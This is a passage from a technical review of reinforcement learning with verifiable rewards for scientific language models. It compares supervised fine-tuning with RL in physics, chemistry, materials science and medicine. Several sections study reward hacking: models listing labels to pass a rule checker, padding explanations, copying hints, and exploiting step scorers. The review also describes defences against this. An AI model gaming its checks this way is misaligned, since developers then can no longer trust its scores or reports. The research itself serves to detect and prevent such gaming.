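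Developers can look for such weaknesses before training. In the same study, inspecting 16 programs per problem was enough to predict where the tests would reward faulty code, and repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the reward for faulty code. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing, or feeding the verifier many altered or unusual answers to see which it wrongly accepts. Fuzzing costs far less than a training run, but it finds only the faults that its test answers expose.

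### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

A model can also pass a check without doing the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west, the rule could be that trains with a red car go east.

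The verifier applied the model's rule to the listed trains and checked the directions. The answer "train 0 goes east" passed, although it isn't a rule and can't predict where a new train will go. Some models made lists of such answers look like rules, for example by writing that a train goes east if it has car 0_1, or car 1_1, and so on.

The team detected answers that listed names instead of stating a rule by checking each answer again with all the trains and cars renamed. A rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. GPT-5-nano gave answers that passed only the first check on 184 of the 250 hardest problems. GPT-5-mini did so on none of 1,000 problems at its lowest reasoning effort, but on more than 80 at its highest. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models gave no such answers.

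Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to RLVR, but OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models, so the comparison is only suggestive. The evidence from the open models is clearer, since OLMo-3 32B gave no such answers and OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more RLVR, gave 13.

The strongest evidence comes from two training runs of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model that differed only in the verifier. In the run with the original verifier, the original reward and the reward after renaming rose together until about step 250. The original reward then kept climbing while the reward after renaming levelled off, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the run that used the renamed trains for the training reward, the gap stayed near zero.

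Renaming takes little work because a program does it. It works only where names don't affect the answer, and the team tested it on one kind of puzzle, with one training run for each verifier. For scientific questions where the model must find a law behind some measurements, a similar safeguard would be to test the proposed law on measurements the model hasn't seen.

### When the reward rises and correctness falls

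In Helff and colleagues' experiment the model stopped improving. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when it will get worse. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of those that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the share of right answers is p(1 − q). This falls while the reward rises if

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

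For example, suppose the verifier accepts 60% of answers at first and half of those are wrong, so 30% of all answers are both accepted and right. If acceptance rises to 90% but 70% of the accepted answers are wrong, that share falls to 27%.

Two things can make q grow. First, accepted errors that are already common earn a large part of the total reward, so training reinforces them strongly. Second, a change that makes right answers more likely can increase the probability of accepted errors even more, if the two share features. In small simulations, accuracy rose throughout when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the beginning when 50% were wrong.

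The team then trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of each answer. Each question included a hint in which the last two digits were right and the rest were wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. The warm-up examples were 30% right answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were right.

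Moya and colleagues designed the task to make cheating easy, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary training. But Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues with much less cheating in the warm-up data, only 1.2% of traces. Two of the six models still began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Removing the cheating traces before the warm-up prevented this, but finding them requires a better check than the training verifier.

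Moya and colleagues also proved that no analysis of the training record alone can reliably reveal wrong answers that the verifier accepted. The questions, answers and rewards would be the same whether every accepted answer was right or half of them were wrong, so logging more data from the same verifier doesn't help.

Their remedy is to have a more reliable source audit some of the accepted answers. They then correct each update to make the audited errors less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance, so the probability those errors lose goes to right answers. On the digit task, accuracy reached 97.2% when the team audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when it audited a quarter. A program did the audits here, but for molecules or hypotheses, auditing even a quarter could require many thousands of expert judgements or experiments. The method's guarantee also assumes that the audits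 are correct and cover the errors well.

### Padding an explanation

The digit verifier missed errors because it checked only part of the answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that miss errors in an explanation. In the study, models explained why a security rule had allowed or blocked an action. Each rule considers up to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, with 124,416 possible combinations. A program can check all of them and identify exactly which features determined each decision.

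The exact verifier scored every explanation, penalising missing and irrelevant features. The models trained on scores from other verifiers, most of which had a particular flaw. All runs started from the same four-billion-parameter model and lasted 150 steps. Where there are two scores, the team ran the experiment twice.

| Verifier used for training | Exact score afterwards |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.731 |
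| Exact verifier | 0.838, 0.905 |
| A language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Uses an outdated version of the rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Checks only for missing features | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

When trained with the flawed verifier in the last row, the model learned to cite almost every feature. Suppose three features determine a decision and an explanation cites those three and five others. The flawed verifier gives the explanation full marks because the eight features are enough to fix the decision. The exact verifier gives it about 0.55 because only three of the eight are relevant. An explanation that cites just two of the three would score 0.80 with the exact verifier and less than full marks with the flawed one.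 In the first of the two runs, the flawed verifier's score ended at 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667.

The random misreadings did about as much harm over these 150 steps, so random errors can't be assumed to be harmless. Misreading each of ten features 15% of the time changes about 80% of the explanations.

The padding appeared again when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. The flawed verifier lowered the exact score in all ten repeat runs, but the effect was statistically clear in only seven. The drop ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and none of the team's proposed explanations accounted for the difference.

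The remedy for padding is to penalise irrelevant features as well as missing ones. To detect the problem before training, the team wrote explanations of known quality and counted how often each verifier preferred the worse of two. The verifier that rewarded padding preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time, and the one that checked only the decision did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. This audit takes little computing, but someone has to decide what a bad answer looks like and write examples.

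### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The verifier that checked only the decision graded every decision correctly. But the model already made the right decision almost every time, so its attempts got equal rewards and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Its explanations did not improve. ether0's verifier would likewise miss a hydrogen miscount that still led to ethyl acetate.

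One remedy is to score the steps, as Sci-PRM does, but a model can learn to exploit the scorer. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Agrawal, Liu and Huang in which a model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% when a step-scoring model supplied its reward. Gupta and Joshi also cite work in which 43% of the improvement in step scores disappeared when the researchers reworded the model's responses, so style accounted for much of the improvement.

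Agrawal and colleagues avoided the problem by using step scores only when every attempt at a question had failed. This gives the model something to learn from on hard questions and requires a step-scoring model but no extra answer keys. However, it does not solve the original problem. When at least one attempt succeeds, the step scores are not used, so a lucky right answer still earns full credit.

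For some questions, a developer can instead make wrong reasoning lead to a wrong answer. Sim2Reason's filter discards physics problems whose answer stays the same when part of the scene is removed. This requires more simulation and leaves fewer questions, and the filter catches only the mistakes that its changes to the scene expose.

### Why ether0's reasoning drifted

ether0's traces also changed in ways that had nothing to do with whether the chemistry was right, as invented words and other languages crept in. Its verifiers ignored the wording of the reasoning, and GRPO credits every token in a successful attempt. If a successful trace happens to contain an odd word, training makes that word more likely, even if it contributed nothing. The only force against this is the small penalty for moving away from a reference model. This mechanism is enough to explain some drift, though it doesn't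 show whether ether0's invented words were useless or had become a kind of shorthand. Either way, a chemist would find the reasoning harder to check.

Narayanan and colleagues filtered out garbled and foreign-language traces before merging the specialists. Discarding these traces does little harm when there are plenty of correct responses, but the filtering happened only once, and the final round of GRPO again did not reward readable reasoning.

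DeepSeek-AI dealt with the same problem during reinforcement learning. For R1, it added a reward for the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language, which made the traces more readable but slightly reduced accuracy. This reward can keep a trace in English, but it doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound.

### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward has nothing to do with their answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, R. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

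A random reward has a J of 0, so it can't tell the model which answers are right. Researchers have proposed three main explanations:

- **Clipping.** GRPO's limit on the size of each update may favour what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which helps it with mathematics, and training may have strengthened that habit.
- **Contamination.** The model may have seen the test questions before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
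- **Model strength.** A stronger model makes fewer wrong attempts for the random rewards to reinforce. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) supports this view, finding the effect of clipping too small to explain the gains and reporting gains in models outside the Qwen family.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found large gains on arithmetic problems. The problems were newly generated, so contamination can't fully explain the gains. They compared two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one saved at the end of general pre-training and the other early in a stage with more task-focused data. Both trained on the same saved attempts with the same random rewards, so neither the quality of the attempts nor chance differences in the rewards could explain a difference between the versions.

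| Attempts written by | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain over 16 runs | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets of attempts. The average gains are much smaller than the best ones, because random rewards push runs in different directions and a few happen to go well.

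In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with meaningless tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The team concludes that the model already had the ability to solve the problems and that training with the instruction made that ability easier to use.

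A gain after RLVR is weak evidence that the model learned something new from the verifier, because random rewards in the Qwen experiment produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The same caution applies to results that use Qwen2.5-Math and older mathematics tests, including much of Ma and colleagues' evidence for ReLIFT. ether0's gains are harder to explain this way, because it started from a Mistral model and its tasks included some on which the model had almost no success before training.

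The obvious control is to train a second copy of the model with random rewards and subtract its gain from the first copy's. Gupta and Joshi also recommend trying more than one family of models and using tests published after the models' training data ends. The extra runs are expensive, and the results of random rewards vary so much that one repeat might not be enough. The control also doesn't show why the random rewards helped.

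### How little of the evidence comes from science

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Only seven tested a defence against learnable false acceptances during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The controlled experiments described above used arithmetic, puzzles about trains, strings of digits, security rules and Python code.

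The direct evidence from science is mainly error rates for answer-checkers and rubric judges, along with FutureHouse's account of the loopholes that ether0 found. Those loopholes look like errors that a model can learn to trigger, because the peroxides and nitrogen chains kept appearing. Arunkumar and colleagues could run an exact verifier beside a flawed one for security rules, but chemistry has no exact verifier. To measure how far ether0's reward diverged from its true performance, chemists would have to try to make a sample of the molecules that its verifier accepted at different points in training.

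## What direct comparisons in science show

Few teams have compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards by training the same model on the same scientific problems. Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first such comparison in theoretical physics in *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*. SFT did better on new problems resembling the training set, while reinforcement learning did better on problems from textbooks and research manuscripts.

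### Quantum field theory

Woodward and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro write problems in quantum field theory, which describes particles and the forces between them. The problems covered a list of topics ranging from advanced undergraduate to postgraduate level, and Gemini also wrote a solution, a reference program and test inputs for each one. To limit repetition, its prompt included summaries of earlier problems on the same topic. The team kept a problem only if Gemini rated it excellent on every quality measure and GPT-5 then solved it at the first attempt. Of 1,452 problems in the easy set, 1,106 passed both filters. Generating and checking all the team's problems, including two harder sets, cost about $2,500.

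The model must write its answer as a Python function. The verifier runs that function and the reference program, usually on five inputs, and accepts the answer if the outputs differ by no more than 0.000001. This avoids comparing formulas symbol by symbol, but each problem has to specify its sign conventions. Some of the stated conventions revealed much of the method, and when the team corrected them in the test problems, the RL model's score fell from about 60% to 54%.

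The team started with a seven-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's solutions. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with 32 attempts per question. For SFT, they had a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, attempt each problem five times and kept the traces that reached the right answer. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct after training on the easy set.

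| Test problems | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, model-written | 39.4 | 58.4 | 54.1 |
| Medium, model-written | 26.7 | 45.4 | 43.2 |
| Hard, model-written | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Adapted from textbooks and courses | 8.8 | 10.1 | 14.4 |
| Adapted from physics manuscripts | 19.1 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| TPBench, a private set by physicists | 25.7 | 29.0 | 31.4 |

RL's leads on the textbook and manuscript problems are several times the sampling error, but its lead on TPBench is not, since each score there is uncertain by about 1.5 points. These errors reflect only how much scores vary between repeated attempts. The table compares one training run of each kind, and a second run might give different results.

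SFT's lead on the easy problems depended on the choice of teacher. Traces from gpt-oss-120B brought the model to 50.4% and traces from Qwen3.5-122B to 47.3%, both below the RL score. The most useful teacher solved the fewest problems. Woodward and colleagues suspect that its traces suited the small model because they were closest in length and style to the small model's own. SFT on the medium set, or on all three sets together, transferred better to the human-written problems than SFT on the easy set, so the table may overstate RL's advantage on those problems.

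### How the physics errors changed

The team had a language model reduce wrong attempts to their main steps and label the mistakes. Ten problems were among the 20 most improved under both methods. The original model failed 721 of its 1,000 attempts at these ten problems, compared with 214 after SFT and 240 after RL.

Factual errors, such as misremembering the square of a standard matrix, fell from 0.55 per wrong attempt to 0.32 after SFT and 0.28 after RL. Mathematical errors rose from 0.50 to 0.60 and 0.64, because they made up more of the remaining errors. SFT and RL had nearly the same effect, contrary to the common view that SFT teaches facts and RL teaches strategy. The RL reward only indicates whether an answer is right or wrong, so the model had probably already recalled the correct facts in some of its attempts, and RL made it do so more often.

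The two methods had different effects on backtracking. The team counted phrases in which the model corrects itself, such as "Let me recalculate":

| Corrections per attempt | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 12.9 | 10.4 | 20.6 |
| Wrong attempts | 31.4 | 19.9 | 27.7 |

Woodward and colleagues conclude that RL moved backtracking towards problems the model could solve. Part of the rise in the first row may have occurred because the RL model solved harder problems, which need more correction. But the SFT model solved slightly more of the same problems than before, with less backtracking, so harder problems can't be the whole explanation.

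### Larger quantum circuits

A harder test of generalisation is to make the problem bigger. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning*, Ip, Myers and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the results of measuring a quantum circuit, a sequence of operations, called gates, on quantum bits (qubits). The state of n qubits is a list of 2ⁿ numbers, and each gate changes the list.

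An ordinary simulator wrote the worked solutions, giving the full list after every gate. One model learned from these by SFT alone. Another had SFT followed by GRPO, with a reward of 1 if its predicted probabilities were close enough to the true ones. Training used circuits of one to five qubits and up to 50 gates. The scores below are F1 scores for identifying the likeliest outcomes in circuits without adjustable rotations:

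| Model | Same sizes as in training | 51–70 gates | 6–7 qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 0.616 | 0.523 | 0.476 |
| SFT | 0.988 | 0.948 | 0.000 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.967 | 0.900 | 0.045 |

Ip and colleagues emphasise that the model generalised somewhat to larger circuits after GRPO but collapsed after SFT alone. However, the untrained model did far better than either, so training had weakened an ability the model already had. With adjustable rotations, the untrained model again did best, scoring 0.428, compared with 0.265 after GRPO and 0.084 after SFT.

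In the six-qubit example the team examined, both trained models wrote 32 numbers for the state, as they would for five qubits, instead of the 64 it needs. The GRPO model then gave its final answer in six-digit strings, which is the right length, while the SFT model gave five-digit ones.

Even this small advantage may not come from GRPO. The SFT-only model trained on circuits alone, while the other model's SFT stage mixed 50,000 circuits with 100,000 mathematics and programming solutions by DeepSeek-R1, added to preserve its general reasoning. A fairer comparison on larger circuits would use a model trained on the mixed data without GRPO. The team did test that intermediate model, and GRPO made its probabilities more accurate, partly by shortening traces that had exceeded the length limit.

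### New crystals and properties

*Mat-Pref* (Leung, Kim and Park, 2026) tests generalisation in materials science. Each question asks which element to substitute into a crystal. One example asks whether barium, calcium, lead or cadmium should replace the strontium in SrTiO₃ to give the most negative formation energy, a measure of stability. The answer, calcium, comes from density functional theory (DFT) calculations in the Materials Project, a public database. A high score therefore means agreement with DFT, including any errors in its results.

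The team trained Qwen3-8B on 7,287 questions about eight families of crystal structure. They first used SFT on explanations that DeepSeek-R1 wrote with access to the correct answers, then GRPO on the same questions.

| Test questions | Untrained Qwen3-235B | SFT | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| New crystals in familiar families | 43.8% | 44.9% | 65.2% |
| Three unseen families | 45.4% | 47.9% | 71.6% |
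| Band gaps of crystals seen only in formation-energy questions | 53.3% | 50.2% | 60.0% |

When the team repeated the training with Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO also raised scores on all three tests, by 21.4, 15.6 and 4.7 points. The band-gap questions for unseen families more often involved metals such as aluminium, for which simple rules about size work well, so the higher score on those families doesn't mean that the model reasoned better about them. On formation energy alone, the model scored 71.2% on familiar families and 69.9% on unseen ones, which is good evidence that the skill carried over.

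The last row is weaker evidence of transfer between properties, because training included 1,592 band-gap questions about other crystals. The test covers new combinations of crystal and property, not a property absent from training.

SFT took about five minutes and GRPO about two and a half hours. The gains therefore reflect both GRPO and much more computing, and longer SFT might have produced some of them.

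### Chemistry, biology and medicine

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each stage of training improved chemical reaction prediction. Qwen3-8B began at 1.2%. SFT on traces from a stronger model, Kimi K3, raised its score to 31.0%, and SFT on Qwen's own correct attempts raised it to 38.9%. Finally, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer a right attempt to a wrong one, raised it to 42.8%. The last two stages both train on attempts that a program has checked, though neither is GRPO.

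Imitation produced most of the improvement, and nearly all of it when the student model was stronger. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed Kimi K3 after supervised fine-tuning on the same traces, and self-training then added little. The Qwen model was already right in 85.8% of its attempts at the training questions, which left few mistakes to learn from.

This result weakens the argument that imitation limits a student to what its teacher can do. The teacher, Kimi K3, scored only 57.4% on the test, but it saw the recorded product of each training reaction before explaining it. A teacher can therefore write useful solutions to problems it would fail, if it has the answers. Even the small student beat Kimi K3 on oxidations, reductions and the removal of protecting groups. Most of those questions omit the reagent that drives the reaction, and Kimi K3 tended to conclude that nothing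 would happen. The student may have done better there partly because it was familiar with what the dataset leaves out.

The biology evidence leans towards RL. RL beat SFT on BioAlchemy's questions, though a fairly weak teacher generated the SFT traces. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a task on which longer RL helped mainly with unfamiliar data. Between two and 16 passes through the training questions, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.980 to 0.952 on familiar data and rose from 0.783 to 0.838 on unfamiliar data. Stopping when the familiar score peaked would have left the unfamiliar score more than 0.05 lower.

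In medicine, the results depend heavily on what the model learned during SFT. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tests whether a model can question a simulated patient, use the required tools and reach a diagnosis. SFT on successful consultations raised Qwen3-4B's diagnostic accuracy on 50 tasks from 26% to 39%, and its coverage of essential questions from 39.7% to 77.5%. Thirty steps of GRPO then raised diagnostic accuracy to 42% or 44%, depending on the reward, but the margins of error are consistent with no gain.

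*Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (2026) reports a much larger effect on one set of radiology reports. A Llama model's reasoning recall fell from 0.171 to 0.000 after SFT, then rose to 0.647 after GRPO. SFT seems to have taught the model disease labels without reasoning, so this result is weak evidence about worked solutions. A Phi3 model scored about 0.71 on the same reports both before and after GRPO.

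### After "SFT memorises, RL generalises"

Many researchers sum up the difference with the title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. According to *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), the paper compared the methods on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, and found that models trained with SFT did poorly on unfamiliar versions while those trained with RL did better. *Reasoning Before Translation* also cites Med-RLVR, a 2025 medical study in which RL beat SFT by eight points on unfamiliar multiple-choice questions.

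Later results mostly agree that RL transfers better than SFT, but the claim that SFT memorises and RL generalises is too strong. SFT on easy physics problems raised the score on the medium set by 18.7 points, which memorising the easy problems would not have done. GRPO also failed to remove the dependence on five qubits in Ip and colleagues' model.

Researchers have proposed several reasons for RL's advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL favours solutions close to the starting model, which would help the model keep old skills. In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) propose that polished solutions never show how to leave a dead end.

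### A theorem about backtracking

Wei and Kim represent a problem as a maze. A path leads from the start to a fork with W branches, and the goal is at the end of one of them. Each branch contains K obstacles in a row, and each obstacle is a pair of points joined by L parallel edges. Any of the L edges works in the forward direction.

The model chooses its next move using only the edge it has just crossed and its direction of travel. It has no information about which branch holds the goal, so it will often reach a dead end and have to return to the fork. At first it has the map and picks among the available edges at random.

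Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on shortest paths, which never go backwards. The model learns to keep moving forwards, but its behaviour when facing backwards stays random. Suppose it has reached a dead end and come back across one obstacle. One edge leads further back and L edges lead across the obstacle again, so a random choice takes it further back with probability 1/(L + 1). Otherwise it turns round and, as trained, moves forwards all the way to the dead end. Each extra obstacle multiplies the expected time to escape by roughly L.

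RLVR trains on the model's own walks, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal minus a penalty for length. Those walks include dead ends, and the penalty favours leaving them quickly. Wei and Kim prove that the model learns to keep going back until it reaches the fork. The expected search times are

$$T_{\text{RLVR}} = \Theta(WK), \qquad T_{\text{SFT}} = \Theta(WL^{K})$$

where Θ means "grows in proportion to". In the team's simulation, with 15 branches, 15 obstacles per branch and five edges per obstacle, the RLVR model needed about 900 steps. For the same maze, WLᴷ is about 460 billion.

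The gap shrinks if a separate program stops the model from crossing the same edge twice in the same direction. SFT then takes time proportional to WKL, which is slower than RLVR by only a factor of L. The gap disappears if SFT trains on the RLVR model's own walks, because these show how to go back. The weakness is therefore in the examples rather than in SFT itself, and distillation can pass on what a model has learned through RL.

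The proof covers a very simple model that already has the whole map. It also assumes that the worked solutions contain no mistakes or abandoned attempts, which is true of most textbook solutions but not of many reasoning traces.

Aneesh and colleagues' chemistry results match the first part of this account. Only 11% of Kimi K3's traces contained a backtracking phrase. Qwen3-8B backtracked in every trace before SFT, but in only 13% afterwards and 15% after self-training. Asking the trained model to consider alternatives made these phrases 2.4 times as frequent without improving its accuracy. One possible reason is that a dead end in the maze is obvious, whereas a model gets no signal that it has predicted the wrong product.

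The model was also poor at judging when to revise its answers. When the team told it that an answer was wrong, whether or not it was, its accuracy fell by 3.7 points in tests after the first SFT stage and by 9.2 points in tests after DPO. Training on verified answers had made the model more accurate but also more likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged.

### New ability or greater reliability

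Wei and Kim's SFT model would eventually reach every goal, so RLVR shortens the search but doesn't make any new goal reachable. Researchers disagree about whether the same is true of language models.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that RLVR does not extend a model's reasoning beyond what the base model can already do. They compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often solved more. Models distilled from a stronger teacher could solve problems that the original models could not.

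RLVR can raise a model's average pass@1 while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and RLVR raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but with 256 attempts the original model has a 99% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can solve only one. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) draw a similar contrast from an analysis of reasoning paths in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*.

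The main reply is that most RLVR runs are too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They periodically reset the reference copy in the drift penalty so the model could move further from its starting point. On some tasks, the trained model kept its lead over the original at high k, and it learned to solve puzzles that the original had failed on every attempt. The gains were smallest where the original model was already strong, as in much of mathematics.

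Results on scientific tasks partly support both sides. In the physics study, RL raised pass@5 from 33.0% to 39.8% on the manuscript problems, while SFT left it at 32.2%. On TPBench, RL raised single-attempt accuracy by 5.7 points but pass@5 by only 0.8, which suggests that the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve. On the easy set, SFT raised pass@5 by 14.4 points and RL by 6.0. But five attempts are too few to test Yue and colleagues' claim, which is about dozens or hundreds of attempts.

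Leung and colleagues argue that GRPO made their model more reliable. Part of their evidence is that the SFT version already found the right answer at least once in eight tries about 90% of the time, but random guessing among four options would do the same (1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90). Their stronger evidence is that a majority vote over eight SFT answers recovered only 11% to 28% of GRPO's gain.

In chemistry, voting came closer to replacing further training. When Aneesh and colleagues took the most common of nine answers from their first-stage model, it matched or beat a single answer from the final model in eight of the ten largest reaction classes. This suggests that self-training mostly strengthened answers the model already favoured. *PertMind* (2026) used measured gene responses as rewards. It reports that the trained model could also identify which intervention had caused a response, a task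 it hadn't trained on. Here too, the paper's interpretation is that training made the model rely more on strategies it already had.

The strongest scientific example of RLVR appearing to add an ability is ether0's retrosynthesis run, which began at 0% and improved after a few lucky successes. If the starting model succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, it would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, so a normal pass@k test would almost certainly count the skill as absent. Whether RLVR adds an ability or strengthens an existing one therefore depends on how rarely a model can succeed and still be counted as having the ability.

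For most scientific uses, whether RLVR teaches a model anything new matters less than one would expect from the dispute. A programmer can run 256 candidate programs and keep one that passes, but a chemist can't make 256 candidate molecules to find one that works. Raising the chance of success on a single attempt from 2% to 90% would therefore be valuable even if the model learned nothing new. Pass@k matters more when choosing what to train next, because it shows whether RLVR has any correct answers left to reinforce.

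### How fair the comparisons are

None of these studies compares RLVR with solutions written by human experts. The SFT traces in the physics, materials and reaction-prediction studies came from larger models, which in the last two studies had the answer in advance. Ip and colleagues' traces came from a simulator. They are correct apart from rounding, but they follow one mechanical procedure and include none of the choices an expert would make.

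The RL results also depend partly on stronger models. Woodward and colleagues point out that frontier models wrote the problems and answer keys in their study, so both SFT and RL were forms of distillation. Their starting model had also learned from R1's solutions, so the RL run was SFT followed by RL. The materials and circuit studies had no RL-only run, so they measure what RL adds after SFT.

In the physics study, RL took 640 processor-hours, while SFT took five, plus 144 to generate traces from three teachers for all the problem sets. SFT therefore needed much less computing for its result on the easy problems, but nobody knows how it would have done on the others with four times the budget. Both methods also had some help from the test set. The team chose the RL model's stopping point by its score on the easy test problems, and used the same problems to compare teachers for SFT.

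Some comparisons apply RL and SFT to different models. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores on MedQA, a medical exam, after RL on a seven-billion-parameter model and SFT on a 32-billion-parameter one. The RL model's score fell 1.0 point on the English version and rose 0.1 points on the Chinese version, while the SFT model's score rose 5.5 points on the English version and fell 2.6 on the Chinese. RL may disturb existing knowledge less, but the difference in model size could also explain the result.

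### Holding expert time equal

None of the studies described here gives both methods the same number of expert hours, which is the comparison that a laboratory with a fixed budget needs. Suppose it has 500 hours of chemists' time for training a model to plan syntheses. On the earlier assumptions of 1.5 hours per checked solution, 200 hours per verifier and five minutes per answer, it could divide them in three ways:

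| Training | Use of 500 expert hours |
|---|---|
| SFT | 333 worked solutions |
| RLVR | One verifier and 3,600 checked answers |
| SFT, then RLVR | 100 worked solutions, one verifier and 1,800 checked answers |

All three runs should start from the same model, preferably one with published training data, so the team can check whether that model has already learned from another model's reasoning. A fourth run on model-written solutions would separate the effect of human writing from the effect of SFT itself. The chemists should include failed routes in some of their solutions, since Wei and Kim's theorem suggests that leaving them out would put SFT at a disadvantage.

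SFT on 333 solutions needs very little compute, and increasing it to match RLVR would only overfit the model. Reporting each method's accuracy at several amounts of compute would be better. The team should also repeat each run and try a second family of models.

Chemists who took no part in the training should write the test questions and grade the answers without knowing which model produced them. Grading with the training verifier would favour the model trained with it. The questions should cover familiar and unfamiliar types of molecule, and a related task such as predicting side products. The chemists would also need to run the reactions for a sample of the plans.
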